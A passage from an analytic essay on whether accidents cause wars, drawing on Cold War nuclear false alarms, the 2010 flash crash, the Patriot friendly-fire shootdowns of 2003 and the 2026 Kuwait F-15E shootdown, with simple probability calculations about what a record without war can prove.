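*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debates those choices. Marc Trachtenberg, who has written on the "accidental war" question for decades, doubts that the war came about "by timetable", with rigid mobilisation plans overwhelming the diplomats. (Danzig relies on a version of the timetable idea.) One of Trachtenberg's reasons is that there was not much diplomacy to overwhelm. The continental governments gave very little attention to the terms of a possible settlement, and the main attempt at mediation, by the British foreign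 secretary, came at the last minute.

His other reason is that governments negotiate as they approach the brink of war, because the danger of war makes them willing to compromise. A government that concedes early may give up more than it needs to. Germany's failure to show real interest in a settlement until the very end may therefore have been hard bargaining, and does not prove that the military had taken over.

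Trachtenberg's two critics in the debate rejected much of his article, but neither blamed the war on an accident. Dale Copeland argued that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. Stephen Schuker largely agreed.

Other scholars give error a larger role. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe three main versions of the view that Germany caused the First World War, and two of them treat the war as inadvertent. In one of those two, Germany knowingly risked a continental war to make gains, and the gamble failed. Joseph Nye wrote in a 2014 essay for Project Syndicate that the war was not purely accidental, since Austria attacked deliberately, but that human errors were among the factors that made it more likely.

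Trachtenberg's point about bargaining is also a problem for the strongest form of scepticism. Two nuclear powers would regard an all-out war as a disaster, so neither can easily threaten to start one on purpose. Much of the pressure to settle must then come from the danger that leaders will lose control of events. If leaders knew that accidents could never start a war, they would have less reason to back away from a confrontation.

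### Accidents that governments absorbed

The best evidence for the sceptics is a series of accidents that killed people, or could have, and after which nobody went to war.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board, including a member of the US Congress. The crew had apparently set the autopilot wrongly, and Soviet commanders mistook the airliner for an American spy plane. President Reagan called the attack a massacre but responded with diplomatic and aviation sanctions.

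On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. China released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry".

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India waited two days before admitting the mistake and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry.

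Pottinger and Turpin add the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and argue that neither it nor the EP-3 collision created a serious possibility of war. These cases are good evidence that a government can suffer a shocking loss without feeling obliged to fight. The loss of flight 007 is especially strong evidence because it came in one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

But in all of these cases the affected government had days to decide how to respond and no reason to think that a larger attack was coming. The BrahMos missile arrived alone, in a quiet month, and did not explode. Bloomberg reported at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because something about the launch seemed amiss. In May 2025, when the two countries were bombing each other, India reportedly deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases,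 and Pakistani officers could hardly have recognised an accidental launch that week.

### The Cuban crisis of 1962

People who worry about accidental war rely most on the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it blockaded the island. The Americans then had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviets about 3,000, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. During the crisis, several things went wrong within about a day.

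On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's permission, but President Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had decided to escalate. They had agreed beforehand to bomb the missile site responsible if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose to wait. Nobody corrected the Americans' mistake during the crisis, which began to ease the next day when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. CNAS cites Kennedy's decision as an example of the restraint that leaders often show when the stakes are high.

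The same day another U-2, which was collecting air samples near the North Pole, flew by mistake over the Soviet Far East. The northern lights had prevented its pilot from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. He took more than an hour to leave Soviet airspace and landed in Alaska with an empty fuel tank. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

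The most famous incident, involving the Soviet submarine B-59, is also the most disputed. American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to make the submarine surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but the explanation apparently never reached B-59, which was out of radio contact and carrying a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, one of its officers, said decades later that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans doubted that the captain gave such an order. In another account, the alarm came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft dropped flares and fired their guns nearby, and ended when the officers saw a destroyer signal an apology by lamp. If either account is accurate, correcting the mistake took minutes and depended on which officers happened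 to be there.

The next morning a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile had been launched from Cuba and would land near Tampa, Florida. An operator had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and staff there confused the two. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, had time to pass the report on but not to check it. Its officers learned that the report was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

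The crisis helped cause some of these mistakes. The US Air Force had hurriedly turned the New Jersey radar towards Cuba, and other radars that might have checked its report were not working. At a base in Montana, engineers rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service. Drawing on Sagan's research, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) recount in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that only one launch control centre was ready and the missiles had no coded locks. A single crew was therefore physically able to launch them without authorisation.

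Historians now take such episodes more seriously. In *The Missiles of 1962* (2025), Katzenstein, like Sagan, treats organisational malfunction as a possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war. The journalist Michael Dobbs, writing for the United States Institute of Peace (2008), argued that the danger came less from what the two leaders wanted than from events they did not control. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of recent scholarship, finds that historians increasingly describe the outcome as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe".

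The sceptics can fairly reply that both leaders badly wanted to avoid war and succeeded. But Kennedy could show restraint only in decisions he knew about, such as whether to bomb a missile site, and nobody had told him about the torpedo. Firing it would not have made nuclear war certain, because Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to decide how to respond, though under much worse conditions.

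### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had somehow entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and established within about six to eight minutes that the alarm was false.

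On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD's computers constantly sent out messages to test the connection, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so screens elsewhere showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the warning against NORAD's own sensors, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. Engineers traced the fault only after it recurred three days later.

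The best-known story from these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the alarm of November 1979. But that alarm came during the working day, while the one on 3 June 1980 came in the middle of the night. Gates may have combined the two events. If so, nobody can be sure how close the president came to receiving a false report.

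The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the loss of flight 007. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction within minutes because he did not trust the new system and doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles. He later said he had been only about half sure. Ground radars confirmed that the alarm was false about 15 minutes later, when they would have detected real missiles but showed none.

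The common newspaper description of Petrov as the man who saved the world probably overstates his role. His superiors would also have seen that the radars showed no missiles and wondered why there were only five in the attack, and some specialists in Soviet forces doubt that the leadership would have launched on satellite data alone. The story became public only in the 1990s, and much of it rests on the memories of Petrov and a retired general. It is good evidence that the system produced a convincing false alarm, but weaker evidence that only Petrov's judgement prevented a war.

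All three alarms ended when someone checked information that the fault had not corrupted. This supports the view that good design can keep false alarms under control. But a missile launched from the other side's territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than 10. The check in November 1979 took six to eight minutes, which would have used up most of the time if the alarm had reported a launch from a nearby submarine.

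### What a record without nuclear war can prove

No nuclear war has followed any of these incidents, and sceptics treat this as evidence that the danger was small. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of incidents.

Suppose that each serious incident has the same chance, *p*, of leading to war, and that the incidents are independent of one another. The chance that *n* incidents pass without a war is

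(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Setting this to 5 per cent, as with the weapon that passed 300 trials, gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 20 incidents without a war, the chance per incident could still be as high as about 15 per cent (13.9 per cent by exact calculation). This is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the record is also consistent with a tiny risk.

The table compares three possible values of *p*.

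| Chance of war per incident | Chance of no war in 20 incidents | Chance of at least one war in the next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% |
| 1% | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 12% | 88% |

Twenty safe outcomes are evidence against the last row, because they would be unlikely if it were correct. They barely help to choose between the first two rows, since they would be very likely under either, even though the danger in the second is almost ten times that in the first. A moderate sceptic and a moderate worrier can therefore watch the same history for sixty years without either having to change their mind.

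The upper limit also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. If all of them counted, the upper limit would fall to about 0.26 per cent per alarm. But officers ruled most of them out quickly, so they should not be treated as equal to the November 1979 incident. If only five incidents took place in a real crisis, the upper limit for a crisis is 45 per cent, which provides almost no information.

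The assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful. Engineers repair the fault after each incident, which should make the next one less likely, while a crisis like the one in 1962 produces several faults together. Survivorship also biases the record, because if one of these incidents had destroyed most of the world's cities, few people would be left to study it. Survivors would therefore tend to find a reassuring record whatever the risk had been.

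A 1 per cent annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war adds up to about 39 per cent over 50 years. The United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, have kept missiles ready to fire at each other for about 65 years without a nuclear war. By the same rule, the annual chance, if constant, is probably below about 4.6 per cent. This record is good evidence against the most alarming estimates, but it does little to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent chance.

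### Two attempts to model the danger

Because wars provide no data, some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of accidental war from the probabilities of the events that would lead to it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an outcome back to the combinations of events that could produce it. The outcome in their model is a launch by one country in response to a false warning of attack by the other. A false alarm must occur, pass each level of checking, reach the leaders, and lead them to fire before anyone corrects it.

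The inputs included the rate of false alarms, the share that got past each check, the frequency of crises between the two countries, and the chance that leaders would launch. The researchers could use American records from around 1980 for the first two. The chance of a launch was much harder to estimate, since no leader is known to have faced an uncorrected warning of a full-scale attack. They treated alarms and crises as occurring at random around an average rate, and gave the uncertain inputs ranges instead of single values.

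The resulting annual probability ranged from about 0.001 per cent to about 7 per cent, depending partly on whether a false alarm could lead to a launch at any time or only during a crisis. Over 50 years, the low figure implies a 0.05 per cent chance and the high figure a 97 per cent chance. The peaceful record since 1960 counts against the top of this range, but even without the highest estimates the range is very wide. The model is more useful for showing that the uncertainty is mostly about how leaders would behave.

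A calculation with invented numbers shows why crises matter so much. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year, and the two countries spend 30 days of every ten years in a crisis. If alarms occur at random, the chance that one falls in a crisis is about 0.8 per cent a year. If leaders would launch in response to one in ten of those alarms, the annual chance of war is about 0.08 per cent, or 4 per cent over 50 years. But if crises make alarms ten times more frequent, as hurried preparations might, the annual chance of war rises nearly tenfold.

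Kempkey and colleagues ask a different question, which is how smaller wars might draw in the great powers. They include wars between a great power and a weaker country, so the war in Ukraine qualifies. Their model of direct escalation multiplies four terms:

risk = *R*<sub>NGPC</sub> × *R*<sub>inv</sub> × *R*<sub>esc</sub> × (1 − *R*<sub>de</sub>).

The first term is the rate of smaller conflicts, and the second is the chance that great powers become involved on opposing sides. The third is the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, for example because their forces run into each other by mistake. *R*<sub>de</sub> is the chance that the powers de-escalate. Kempkey and colleagues call the result a conditional probability, but it includes the rate of conflicts, so it is better understood as an expected number of escalations per year. A second model covers indirect effects,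 such as distrust and arms races, that make every later crisis more dangerous.

They put no numbers into either model and give no overall probability. For the direct route, they judge that great-power involvement and escalation are both "somewhat likely" to increase in the near term as AI spreads, while de-escalation is somewhat likely to become harder. These phrases indicate their confidence that a term will rise or fall, not how much it will change. They concede that the total effect may be small.

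The formula is most useful for interpreting the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the superpowers. A sceptic would say that the pressure to escalate was never very strong. Kempkey and colleagues reply that strong pressure and very successful de-escalation could have produced the same result. If there are ten smaller wars a year, with a 20 per cent chance of opposing involvement, a 10 per cent chance of serious pressure, and de-escalation that works 95 per cent of the time, the formula gives one great-power war in 100 years. If de-escalation works only 90 per cent of the time, the risk doubles, but an observer who sees only the successes would hardly notice the change.

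They attribute the successes partly to decisions that took hours rather than seconds, and to communication between rivals who had learned from earlier crises. They fear that AI could weaken both by speeding up operations and spreading disinformation, but they also expect it to improve early warning. They report serious counterarguments, including that governments often use proxies to avoid fighting each other directly, as Russia did in eastern Ukraine from 2014 until its full invasion in 2022. The stray drones in Estonia fit the model's third term, since a war next door brought foreign weapons into a NATO country. So far they also fit the sceptics' expectation that governments will tolerate such accidents without escalating.

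### Accidents in calm periods and in crises

The sceptics are right that accidents alone rarely cause war. Governments at peace have responded to hundreds of deaths, a stray missile and a bombed embassy without going to war, and no equipment failure forced the great powers' decisions in 1914. This record suggests that the next collision in the South China Sea is unlikely to start a war.

Accidents can still matter in a crisis. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* describes conditions, such as the confusion of war, under which an accidental collision can lead to fighting. Leaders in a crisis already half expect an attack and have less time to check, so they can mistake an accident for an attack and act on that belief. Pottinger and Turpin's distinction between a pretext and a cause works well for a government that has already decided to fight, but it is less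 helpful when a government is undecided, because an accident may then determine whether it goes to war.

The value of *f* in the earlier formula depends on whether an accident happens in a calm period or a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate 1 time in 10,000 in calm periods but 1 time in 20 during a crisis, and that 1 per cent of accidents happen in a crisis. That 1 per cent would then account for over 80 per cent of the danger. A historian who examined 100 accidents would typically find 99 that happened in calm periods and led to nothing, and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the one during a crisis was just as safe.

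Accidents also do plenty of harm without starting a war. No government retaliated with force for flight 007 or for the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, but everyone on board both aircraft died. Blainey's argument is about leaders' decisions, but the worst possible accidents, such as the escape of an engineered virus, would do harm whether or not leaders decided to retaliate.

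## What goes wrong when separately built systems meet

The methods that made aircraft carriers and submarines safer are less useful against accidents like the drone strike at Auvere, because nobody owns all the equipment involved. In a crisis, a government may also find such an accident hard to interpret, because it can see what the other side's equipment did but not why.

### Four ways in which interactions go wrong

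Two systems may fail together because the people who built or ran them made different assumptions. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they met two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The Air Force expected friendly aircraft to use one identification code inside the zone and another outside it. The Army crews did not know this and kept using the outside code, so the fighters got no reply when they queried the inside code. A second, encrypted query also failed, for reasons investigators never settled. The F-15 pilots flew past to check visually, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing 26 people.

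Other accidents happen because a link is broken or missing, so information doesn't reach the people or machines that need it. At Minab, for example, the tool that held an analyst's remark about the school was not connected to the target database. Links can also fail within a single navy. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier the cruiser was protecting. Both aviators ejected safely. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the error.

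Feedback occurs when each system responds to what the other has just done. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American Patriot air-defence radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, who had reason to think a missile would follow, fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. This ended the exchange after one round, but two automatic systems might have continued for many.

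Finally, several systems may depend on the same faulty input or safeguard. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where in 2011 a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Nearly all the generators relied on the same walls, so a single flood could disable them together. Rival armed forces may also share a dependence, for instance on satellite navigation. If interference disrupts the signal, ships on both sides may stray off course at the same time, and each side may mistake the other's movements for the start of an attack.

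Identical software creates a similar problem. Suppose each of 60 air-defence batteries has a 1 per cent chance per day of misidentifying a friendly aircraft. If the errors are independent, the force makes an average of 0.6 errors a day, and six or more batteries err on fewer than one day in 20,000. If one flaw causes all the errors, the average is the same, but all 60 batteries err together on one day in 100 and none err on the other days. Scharre makes the same point, observing that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. A week of tests would probably find no errors in the force with the shared flaw, but might well find several in the force with independent errors, which is safer.

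### Why separate tests miss these faults

Engineers who test a system alone need a stand-in for whatever it will meet, such as a simulated aircraft or a recorded signal. They build the stand-in from their own assumptions, so the test repeats any mistake in them. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's software reported the force of the thrusters in American units and NASA's navigation software expected metric ones. Tests written by the contractor's engineers would probably have used American units too, and so missed the mismatch.

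Linked systems can also have too many combined states to test them all. Suppose a radar has 20 switches or conditions, each with two possible values. This gives about a million states, which a computer checking 1,000 a second would get through in about 17 minutes. If the radar is linked to a launcher that also has 20, the pair has about a trillion states, and the same computer would need about 35 years. In practice, many of these states make no difference, and engineers test the combinations they think matter. But they again rely on their assumptions about the other system to choose those combinations.

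Allies can reduce both problems by bringing their equipment to the same test range, but rivals can't, because each would have to show the other how its weapons behave. Scharre points out that competing firms are unlikely to share their trading algorithms, since anyone who can predict an algorithm can exploit it. An enemy who can predict how a missile battery will behave can exploit it too. Armed forces also avoid using some radar modes in peacetime to keep enemies from recording them, so even a careful observer may not know how the equipment will behave in a war.

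Militaries can at least partly model how their AI systems will interact with an opponent's, so a white paper from EFF, an American digital-rights group, goes too far when it concludes that these interactions will be "impossible to model". Governments buy, steal and capture each other's equipment, and during the Cold War the US Air Force secretly flew Soviet-built fighters in Nevada to learn how to fight them. Planners also may not need a complete model, because in a feedback loop it can be enough to know roughly how strongly the other side responds.

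### How automatic responses reinforce each other

The pricing of a textbook on flies is an unusually clear example of feedback. In April 2011, Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, described how two Amazon sellers came to ask more than a million dollars each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, which kept it slightly cheaper. The other then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not have the book and planned to buy it from the cheaper one if a customer ordered it.

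Each full round multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A price that starts at $100 therefore rises as follows.

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,620 |
| 30 | $125,300 |
| 39 | $1.07 million |

The real prices followed this rule closely. The higher one rose from about $2.2 million on 8 April to about $23.7 million on 18 April, as ten daily rounds would produce. Then somebody apparently noticed, and the price of the cheaper copy dropped to about $106.

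The price rises without limit only when each program responds to the other, so testing them separately would not have revealed the danger. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, the first program would charge $99.83 every day and the second would charge $127.06.

The same arithmetic applies to any two systems that respond in proportion to each other. If one side answers each action with a response *a* times as large, and the other answers with one *b* times as large, then after *n* rounds a disturbance of size *x* has become

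*x* × (*a* × *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose country A sends up *a* aircraft for each one it sees, and country B sends up *b*. The disturbance grows if *a* × *b* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If A sends 12 aircraft for every 10 it sees and B sends 9 for every 10, the product is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the number of aircraft doubles about every nine rounds. B's commanders may think they are the restrained side because they always send fewer aircraft than they see, but the growth would stop only if they sent fewer than 8.3 for every 10.

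Neither country can calculate the product of the two response rates, because each knows only its own. But either can leave a margin for error. If B sends up 5 aircraft for every 10 it sees, the disturbance dies out as long as A sends up fewer than 20 for every 10 it sees. B can do this without knowing anything about A's software, although it may then have too few aircraft in the air if A really is attacking.

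Real forces don't respond in such exact proportions, and an air force has a limited number of aircraft, while a seller can keep raising a price almost indefinitely. Speed also matters. The sellers would have taken 39 days to get from $100 to a million dollars, which gave them plenty of time to check their prices, but at one round per second the same rise would have taken 39 seconds.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

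A much larger case of feedback occurred in the financial system on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate the American markets, reconstructed the event in a joint report published that September.

According to the regulators, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes,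 while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

As a rough estimate, a program that sells 9 contracts for every 100 traded could sustain its own sales once each contract it sells leads to more than about 11 trades. High-frequency traders can easily pass a contract around that often. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

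At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew. The price steadied after trading resumed and soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for a while, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

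Other researchers have disputed the regulators' explanation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market on the day of the crash, and the head of enforcement at one of the regulators called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders behind the crash. The trader later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing (placing orders with no intention of carrying them out). Scharre thinks the analyses at least agree that automated trading made the crash worse. Experts still disagree about the cause, even though the regulators could demand records from every firm. After an incident between two militaries, each government would have only its own records and would probably keep them secret.

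The comparison with combat fails mainly because the exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, so nobody lost money to a competitor who kept trading. Scharre notes that nobody can call a "time out" in a war. A warship can switch off its own automatic fire for five seconds but not the enemy's, and a missile may arrive in that time. A missile strike also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade. EFF adds that markets can usually recover from this kind of failure, while a military may not be able to.

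Markets also have a stabilising force that battles lack. When a share in a sound company falls to a cent, traders can make a large profit by buying it. A commander who sees an apparent attack has no comparable reason to do the opposite of what others are doing. But combat is slower than trading in most respects. Aircraft take minutes to arrive, people still approve most attacks, and a force that fires all its missiles has to reload. The flash crash is better evidence that competing automatic systems can reinforce one another than that a "flash war" would follow the same course.

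Regulators responded by adding more automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. The instability has therefore continued, but there had been no other collapse like the one in 2010 by the time he wrote. Regulators could limit the damage even though they couldn't predict how the programs would interact.

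### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot tracks and classifies objects but fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers had little reason to worry about hitting friendly aircraft there, but the Patriot works in the much more crowded sky below, where Hawley thinks it is far more likely to misidentify something.

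In the first days of the invasion, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry later found that the rules for this classification were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The classification also gave the crew legal grounds to fire in self-defence.

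IFF should have corrected the mistake, but the battery received no friendly reply. The British board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's own equipment. It also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the simpler identification modes. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded more broadly that IFF had "performed very poorly", and said this was no surprise because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the later inquiries found failures on all sides.

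According to the British board, much of the battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had little access to wider information about what was in the air. They had about a minute to decide. Scharre says the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot, while Hawley's account suggests the Army was already using automatic mode. On either account, the crew could have stopped the attack. The missile killed both men on board the Tornado.

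Scharre calls this a failure of three independent safeguards: the software's classification, IFF and the human operator. But the operator was hardly independent of the software, because the crew relied on its label and had little other information. An Army investigation criticised Patriot units for a culture of "trusting the system without question". The accident therefore involved a mismatched assumption, broken links and a crew that relied on the software's wrong label.

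The response to the first shootdown contributed to the second. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference from radars had apparently produced the false track, possibly because the Army had arranged the radars in an unusual way. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

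The Patriot's missile used its own seeker to find the target in the last part of its flight. According to Hawley, the seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby, but Scharre says that Army investigators never established why the missile hit the aircraft. The pilot died, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not stopped the attack after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

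The standby rule shows why a safety measure needs testing with everything around it. "Ready" did not start an attack while the launchers were active, but it amounted to an order to fire once they were on standby in automatic mode. A rehearsal with a simulated false track might have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

How bad this record looks depends on the comparison. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which Army investigators called unacceptable. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties with 60 Patriot batteries in the area, which makes about 2.5 million possible pairs of a flight and a battery. Roughly one pair in a million ended with a Patriot hitting a friendly aircraft, although most flights never came near most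 batteries.

Exercises could find some of the causes of these accidents, and had already found the weakness in IFF. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army trusted automation too much, and a member of the investigating team told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army nonetheless reduced its crews' training and experience between 1992 and the war. The accidents therefore support both the view that better management could have helped and the view that complex systems produce surprises.

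After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign, so there were no more accidents of this kind. There were also no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to intercept. Hawley considers this lucky, because such missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission.

### The shootdown over Kuwait in March 2026

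The public evidence about the shootdown of three American F-15Es over Kuwait is much weaker than the evidence about the Patriot cases, though the incidents look similar at first. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a short statement issued on 2 March, says the jets were "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses", that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

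Many people assumed that a missile battery on the ground had fired. A day later, unnamed people familiar with the incident said that this was no longer the leading theory and that they believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, from the military news site TWZ, relayed a similar Wall Street Journal report based on three people but could not confirm it. These reports may draw on the same few officials. CENTCOM declined to comment on them.

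Unverified videos appear to show a Kuwaiti fighter close to an F-15E that it has just hit, probably with a heat-seeking missile. The short distance makes the incident harder to explain. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. Nobody has said publicly whether the American jets had theirs switched on. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then check visually, and that the lack of a reply alone does not justify an attack.

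The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. The day before, an Iranian drone that radar failed to detect had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba, according to an Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). More drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before the shootdown. Iranian aircraft were also a threat, and a Qatari fighter shot down two of them that week.

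In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot offered some possible explanations but found none convincing. A ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and the pilot might then have seen what he expected to see. An accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. TWZ also mentions speculation that the pilot attacked on purpose, which it finds possible but hard to believe. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) leaves open whether the attack was deliberate or resulted from a series of mistakes.

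TWZ thinks it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times at close range. This is a strong argument against an accidental launch but a weaker one against mistaken identity. If a pilot makes an error once in 1,000 encounters and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion. But a pilot who mistakes a whole formation for hostile may fire on every aircraft in it, so a single mistake may lead to three losses. The American pilots over Iraq in 1994 destroyed both helicopters after a visual check. An honest error is therefore more plausible than if it required three separate mistakes, though this doesn't show that one took place.

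No government appears to have published a cause by early December 2026. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in late September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire and cites only CENTCOM's March report.

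The shootdown is evidence that close allies with American-made fighters can still fail to prevent such a loss, but it doesn't point to a particular cause. Until an inquiry reports, nobody outside it can say which remedy would have prevented it.

### How far the evidence applies to adversaries

The Patriot and Kuwait cases involved allies, and the flash crash involved firms in a regulated market. Allies share codes, equipment and exercises and still sometimes shoot each other down, so a single encounter between rivals is probably more likely to go wrong. But allies fly through the same airspace thousands of times, while rivals mostly keep their distance, so rivals could still have fewer accidents overall. To use invented numbers, if an encounter between rivals were ten times as likely to go wrong but happened only a thousandth as often, rivals would have a hundredth as many accidents as allies.

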